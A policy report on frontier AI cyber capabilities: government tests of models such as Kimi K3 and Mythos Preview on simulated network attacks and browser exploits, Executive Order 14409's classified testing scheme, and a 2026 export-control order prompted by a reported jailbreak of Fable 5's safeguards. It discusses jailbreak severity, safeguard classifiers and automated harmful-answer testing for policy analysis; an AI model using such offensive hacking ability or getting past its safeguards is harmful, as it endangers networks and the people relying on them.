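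Officials should therefore start from the number of attempts an attacker can afford. AISI estimates that a full run of the range with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85 at list prices, so thirty runs would cost about $2,550. More runs would also give testers a more precise result. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to between 21 and 40 per cent, for about $8,500 at the same price. The officials who set the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 also have to choose a number of attempts.

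### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the model's weights by 27 July. It later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 23 July, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

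One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The model must first reach the faulty code and make it crash. It must then read and change the program's memory at will, control the order in which instructions run, and finally run code of its choosing.

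Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20 of them on average. GLM-5.2 also failed to do so on any task, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed every step in one of ten runs. The figures in the table are calculated from the published results as described above.

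| Model | Runs completed | Plausible true success rate (95 per cent interval) | Chance of at least one success in ten tries, at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Under 1 to 45 per cent | 65 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

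UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the comparison does not describe those models as customers receive them. A criminal who cannot get past the American safeguards may well get more help from the weaker Chinese model.

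The assessment also placed Kimi K3 on a common scale of cyber ability. The method is based on item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. A gain of 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the positions of models that took more tests.

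### The open-weight lag and the pace of progress

A developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. The lag between a closed model and an open-weight model of equal skill therefore gives defenders time to prepare. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

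AISI matched each open-weight model with an older closed model that performed about as well. On single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on single-skill tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones".

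Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed in AISI's April test, which suggests a lag of about five months. Jack Clark's forecast of a year to eighteen months for systems like Mythos Preview could still be right, because the open-weight models caught up with earlier models.

AISI gives less weight to the range comparison, which rests on only a few ranges, and does not claim that the lag will stay this short. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Those models were cheap to run, at about $46 per 100-million-token run for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but a low price helps an attacker only if the model has some chance of finishing.

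To measure progress at the frontier, AISI estimates how long each single-skill task would take a human expert. It then finds the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time within 2.5 million tokens. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and almost six times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

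The estimates have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use the suite to find where the model would start to fail. Without the token limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length.

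However, the February figure is fairly stable. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from software tests by METR, a research non-profit. AISI presents the curve as a description of past results, not a forecast.

### Model, tools and test protocol

Mythos Preview scored 3 out of 10 with AISI's tools, on AISI's network and within AISI's budget. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that offensive capability is always a property of the model, tools and test protocol together. If officials attribute the whole score to the model, they may restrict the wrong thing.

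The researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had a very small language model, which runs on a laptop, look for them. They gave it a search for risky patterns in code, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. This combination found all nine flaws. When they removed the pattern search and the hand-made inputs and counted only what the model achieved by itself, it triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to two of the faulty lines.

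Riegler and colleagues had refined their tools against the same nine flaws, so they do not claim that the system would do as well on other software. Results from one small model also cannot show how much tools add to a frontier model. For that they cite Liu and colleagues, who found that one model solved between about 20 and 80 per cent of 89 tasks, depending on the harness.

The range results support part of Riegler and colleagues' argument. Models kept advancing as their token budget grew, and AISI expects further progress beyond 100 million tokens. AISI also says that its single-skill tests understate what models can do because they use a simple scaffold. The choice of model matters too, since the average on the same range rose from 16 steps with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues do not dispute this or claim that tools matter more than models.

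A range score may therefore underestimate what a model can do for an attacker with better tools or more money, and overestimate what it can do against a defended network. A threshold based on such a score needs to specify the tools, the budget and the network. Testers would also have to repeat the test when better tools appear, even if the model has not changed.

A second experiment tested safeguards with 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models. An automated judge found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers in 40 per cent of attempts, but a researcher who read those answers found nothing an attacker could use. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same researcher found usable harmful content in 45.8 per cent of attempts. Only one person read the answers, but three automated graders with a stricter scoring guide also ranked GPT-4o as more harmful. The first judge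 had scored the two models fairly similarly, so a regulator who relied on it would have missed this difference.

Restricting the strongest models may still delay most attackers, because they lack the expertise to build good tools. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions cause some delay, but argue that state-backed groups and organised criminals have the expertise, and that GPT-5.5 finished the same range within weeks of Mythos Preview. (They give its result as 2 of 10 runs, from an AISI report of 30 April. AISI's later figure is 3.) Kimi K3 finished the range about three months after Mythos Preview but produced no complete browser exploit, so the length of the delay depends on the skill in question.

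### CAISI's agreements, publications and capacity

CAISI's voluntary agreements with the five American developers cover joint research and testing before and after release. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement gives no terms for publishing the results.

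CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had evaluated earlier.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to National Cyber Director Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported pause (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website in July, so any pause had at least one exception. In November the Associated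 Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by La Nación).

Testers have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers can train models on questions that circulate widely. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, made this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But testers can publish scores without the questions, so this is not a reason to withhold the scores.

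CAISI is also short of money. Congress gave it $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter from House members in ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP calculates that a loan from a federal technology fund raises CAISI's operating budget to about $15 million, and that doing all the work the administration has assigned it would cost at least $84 million a year.

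NIST's budget figures do not include the size of CAISI's staff, but IFP's estimates imply a rough ceiling. At $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside contractors.

Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Budget slides NIST (2026) presented in June include a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. Congress had not yet decided on the request.

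CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. According to the Associated Press, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since filled in as acting director. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring it more money.

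## Executive Order 14409: voluntary access and a classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of the order concerns the government's own defences, with a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws and deadlines for protecting military and civilian networks. Section 3 covers new AI models. It creates a classified test of hacking ability, leaves the decisive judgement to the Director of the NSA and invites developers to give the government early access.

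### A threshold that developers cannot see

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The framework was ready in August, but the government did not publish it.

The departments' main task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret procedure for measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this gap for Congress to consider. The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, but must consult the National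 Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials.

The phrase "such a determination" is slightly ambiguous. It follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the phrase as giving the NSA the final say over which models qualify. The order names nobody else who could decide that.

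Biden's 2023 order set a published computing threshold that developers could compare with their own computing budgets. The threshold under Trump's order is classified, so a developer whose model completes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten cannot tell whether the threshold is two or five, or whether the NSA uses that kind of test at all. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that the secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The order leaves unclear whether the names of covered models are also secret.

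A developer can decline to join the program but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The designation itself imposes no duty. It brings a model within the early-access scheme and allows CISA to help public agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get the model for their own defence. But a customer or another regulator could treat the designation as official evidence that the model is dangerous, and the developer might never see the test it was based on.

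### Three options and up to 30 days

The order gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, guard against misuse by insiders and limit how officials use it. They can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model early. The order does not make any of these options depend on another.

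Government access lasts for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the government gets the models before those partners do. Several press accounts, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, instead describe a period before public release. The gap between the two can be large. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for months while it stayed closed to the public, and if the 30 days ended at public release, officials could get such a model long after the partners did.

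The order does not set a length for the partner stage or a waiting period between that stage and public release. It does not specify what happens if a developer skips partners. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still complies with the wording.

### An invented model goes through the process

Suppose a company called Tarn Labs is training a model called Kestrel in the autumn of 2026. The dates below are invented, but they follow the text of the order. The unpublished framework may add steps.

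| Date | What happens | How Tarn can walk away | How the government can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Tarn asks whether Kestrel is likely to count as a covered frontier model | Never ask | Decline to assess an unfinished model |
| 10 September | Both sides agree on terms, and NSA testers try an early version | Reject the terms | Reject the terms |
| 25 September | The Director of the NSA designates Kestrel | End the talks, though the label stays | Leave Kestrel undesignated |
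| 1 October | Full government access begins, 30 days before the planned partner release | Offer fewer days, or none | Leave the access unused |
| 15 October | Both sides discuss partners: a browser maker, a grid operator and a group of rural hospitals | Choose the partners alone | Recommend nobody |
| 31 October | The partners receive Kestrel | Cancel or postpone the release | Stop taking part, but without any power under the order to block the release |

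On 20 October the testers find that Kestrel can take over a common type of office router. The router's maker needs six weeks to produce a fix, so officials ask Tarn to wait until December. Tarn may agree out of caution or to keep good relations. If it refuses, the partners get Kestrel on 31 October as planned. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order does not specify what happens if the period ends before the tests are complete, or if the two sides still disagree about a repair.

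Tarn then releases Kestrel to the public on 15 December. By then the government has had full access for 75 days, although the period set by the order lasted only 30. The government had also seen Kestrel earlier, in the September tests, and the order does not specify whether such tests count towards the 30-day limit.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 as authority to make developers obtain a licence, a permit or "preclearance" before they build a new AI model or make it available to others. A licensing or permitting rule would require Tarn to get official permission to build or release its models, while preclearance would require it to submit Kestrel and wait for approval. An official who wants to stop Kestrel therefore cannot rely on section 3.

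This clause limits how officials may read section 3, but it does not remove powers granted by other laws. Washington Technology's description of it as explicitly prohibiting licensing therefore goes further than the text. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Pentagon can still set conditions in its contracts, Congress can still pass a licensing law, and any president can amend the order.

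The order also specifies no consequences for a developer that stays out. Arnold & Porter point out that this leaves agencies room to create incentives, and that standards from a voluntary scheme may later appear in government contracts. Developers that take part face unsettled questions about liability and public requests for their records. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 could protect some of what they share, but when Trump signed the order, Congress had extended that law only until 30 September 2026.

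### How the text changed

Officials had briefly considered a much stronger measure. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, floated a licensing system modelled on the approval of new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 8 May the draft order did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office presented the plan to OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on 19 May, according to *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026). Trump planned to sign the order two days later.

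The leaked May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, allowed up to 90 days of government access. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. An industry source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said companies also did not know whether sharing a model with Washington for so long would stop them from giving it to allied governments for their own safety tests.

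Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had argued against it, partly because he feared that voluntary review would become mandatory. Axios reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump the night before or that morning. Musk said that he and Trump spoke only after Trump had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

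White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross then revived the plan, WIRED reported. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that models would keep getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the plan on the evening of 1 June. Some of those involved had wanted mandatory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme with a 30-day period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

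The May and June texts are otherwise almost the same, and Section 3(c) is identical in both. Axios credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with pushing for that clause, but they cannot have won it in the last round of talks because the draft that Trump refused to sign already contained it.

The other notable change is that the signed order requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary, "through" the Director of NIST, whereas the May draft required consultation with the director. The Secretary was the addition, although Washington Technology treated the reference to NIST as new. Howard Lutnick, who held the post, had played little part in the drafting. One reason, according to *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, was that CAISI already gave him early access to new models. The change gave him a formal role in the process, but only a consultative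 one.

### A larger role for the NSA and a smaller one for NIST

Biden's 2024 memorandum and Lutnick's 2025 statement both gave the lead in voluntary testing to the NIST office that is now CAISI. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) observed. NIST's director has a say in designing the process, but neither the director nor the Commerce Secretary is among the officials whom the head of the NSA must consult about the designation. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

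CAISI's agreements with five developers remained in place, so CSIS expected little change in what companies do and saw the order mainly as extending existing practice to more agencies. Some officials complained that it assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. CSIS also criticised the chief of staff's role as a sign that politics had taken priority over technical knowledge. But under the order she acts through the National Cyber Director, which weakens that criticism.

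The NSA's access to secret intelligence is a good argument for giving it the lead. Senator Ted Budd supported its role because of its cybersecurity expertise, but he wanted CAISI to work beside it and publish what it could, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that handing an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency could cause foreign developers trouble with their own governments.

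### The case for a voluntary scheme and the case against

The administration presents cooperation as a way to gain security without slowing the industry. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Sacks said the shorter period let American laboratories comply without delaying new releases. Anthropic welcomed the order as an important step.

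A voluntary scheme is also quick to build. The President needed no vote in Congress, the agencies had 60 days, and the NSA can change its tests as models improve without publishing a proposed rule and answering comments. Officials can also get better information, because a willing developer can give them a version of its model without safeguards and explain where the model struggles. A company forced to cooperate might supply only what the law requires and fight the rest in court.

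Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein (2026) made the fullest scholarly case for the plan in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. The legal publication Lawfare published it on 26 May, after Trump had refused to sign and while the proposed access period was still 90 days. Lawfare later listed Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from his university. He and Frazier accepted that a developer taking part would release models later than one that did not. They worried that officials could use a secret benchmark and the choice of partners to favour some companies. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff, citing a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. At that pace, the government would have about six models at once under a 90-day period, and about two under a 30-day period.

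Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the order was worth having despite these drawbacks. Without it, they expected officials to keep getting access through private channels, on terms they settled case by case. After a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach. They also took the cancelled ceremony as a sign that this administration would accept nothing stronger than voluntary review, which they thought should be the minimum. In their view, only Congress could provide stability, because a few phone calls had been enough to stop even this order.

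The signing partly addressed the critics' complaint because a formal process now existed. But the export-control action came before the benchmark was due, so the improvisation they feared began at once. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) called the events of the following weeks "vibe policymaking", with no clear standard or predictable process.

Critics who want more security mainly object that developers don't have to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers have less reason to volunteer if they have more to hide. The order also provides no new money, although CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, was already short of staff.

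Other critics fear that the scheme will become compulsory in practice without the protections of a law. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join, joining may become the accepted standard of care, and those that stay out may face informal pressure. The public had no chance to comment on the criteria. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Tarn could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, but Tarn might struggle to show that a label with no legal duties attached had harmed it. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

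Both criticisms depend on how free a developer is to refuse. The government may not see the model that matters most if developers can refuse without consequences. But if refusing puts contracts or export permission at risk, the scheme is close to a licensing system, with no published standard for developers to meet and no clear way to appeal. The Brennan Center thinks developers already expect legal and financial trouble if they release a model over official objections. A statute could require testing and give developers a right to challenge the result, which is one reason some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary scheme.

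## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of new AI models. Anthropic responded to the licence requirement by switching both models off for everyone that evening. The department lifted the requirement eighteen days after imposing it, without publishing the evidence behind it.

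Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous hacking work. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

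| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | The approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

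The first warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every frontier model worried him, but the Commerce Department later restricted only Anthropic's models.

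Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. According to a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials on a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without elaborating. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

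Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He set no end date. The department did not release the letter, which became public when Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

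### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or providing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's staff.

Suppose an insurance company in Ohio uses a programming tool that sends its employees' questions to Fable 5, and one of its programmers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. When that programmer asks a question, Anthropic receives it from the tool's maker and can see an American business at an American internet address, but not who typed it. If Fable 5 answers, Anthropic may have broken the law, and blocking users in other countries would not have prevented it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg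 Traurig, warned that foreign staff could reach the models through internal tools, automated agents and other companies' products as well as by logging in.

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could perhaps have checked the few Mythos 5 partners by hand, but those organisations also employ foreigners. When the department later restored access for some of them, it exempted their foreign employees as well.

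### How a letter to one company can work as a rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Administration Regulations, normally by adding an item or a foreign buyer to a public list. In urgent cases, BIS can send an "is-informed" letter telling a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or a chance to comment.

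BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sell to China, and public rules have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters named particular customers, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that BIS can require a licence without them.

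The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a French colleague controlled drawings for a jet engine has legally exported them to France. The rule counts this as an export because the colleague can carry the knowledge home.

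### The authority that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

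The second provision fits the order badly. It covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order also shut out Canadians and Britons. Lutnick did not name any military-intelligence use for the models. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking skill gives the finding of risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for extending that finding to every foreign person.

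Lawyers argued most about whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer of Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model's weights never leave those servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that technology is not "released" merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. The members who voted for it apparently thought BIS did not yet have that power.

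The department could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's skill just by asking it questions. A rival developer can do this through "distillation", asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the finished program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can slowly reconstruct the source code from it.

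The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer from Fable 5 that explained how to build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology. The theory would not cover harmless answers, such as help with a tax return. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that to justify a ban on all use by foreigners, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. On his reading, the order's legality depended on whether the safeguards worked, a technical question that the two sides were disputing.

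An export control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend. Biden's officials wrote one in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before its main requirements took effect. A weights-only control would not have achieved what officials wanted in June 2026, because ordinary customers never receive the weights. It would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

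One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that no statute gave the department this power, and that Congress must clearly authorise a policy this important. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

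### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

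Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

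Anthropic's 30 June account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is more detailed than its first statement and a little less comfortable for the company. It adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that the account lists for the exploit code, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

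Anthropic made these comparisons about its own product, but some outsiders reached a similar view. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* said that nobody described the abilities in Amazon's report as cutting-edge. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, a security researcher who reviewed the findings saw only questions that a normal defender would ask.

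Both sides may be right about the refusal. A company that thought the danger trivial and had heard no details could well decline to switch off a new product within 90 minutes, and officials could fairly call that a refusal to withdraw it. Sacks's claim that Amodei also would not repair the flaw is more serious. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention a request to withdraw the product or to repair the flaw.

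Kessler gave Congress a third explanation for the order. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the alarm, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI could already have had results, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, CAISI is unlikely to have raised the alarm.

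The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported a different motive for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That motive would fit the military-intelligence provision better than a jailbreak does. But Sacks and Anthropic, who agree on little else, both gave the jailbreak of Fable 5 as the reason.

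### How much a small jailbreak proves

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. For example, Fable 5 might refuse to look for bugs in a student's homework program. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do some of this harmless but blocked work. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws, writing exploits and combining them into an attack. Anthropic classifies Amazon's finding as minor and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

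Officials did not have that analysis on 12 June. A credible company had told them that the safeguards had a weakness, and Anthropic had said publicly that the underlying model could hack better than almost any human. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic had also warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials could reasonably fear that a small weakness would lead to a larger one.

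Officials could recall a model over any jailbreak or only over a universal one, but neither standard works well. If any jailbreak justifies a recall, no developer could keep a frontier model on sale, because every safeguard in use has some weakness. Anthropic made this argument on the night of the shutdown. If officials wait for a universal jailbreak, they act only when attackers may already have one.

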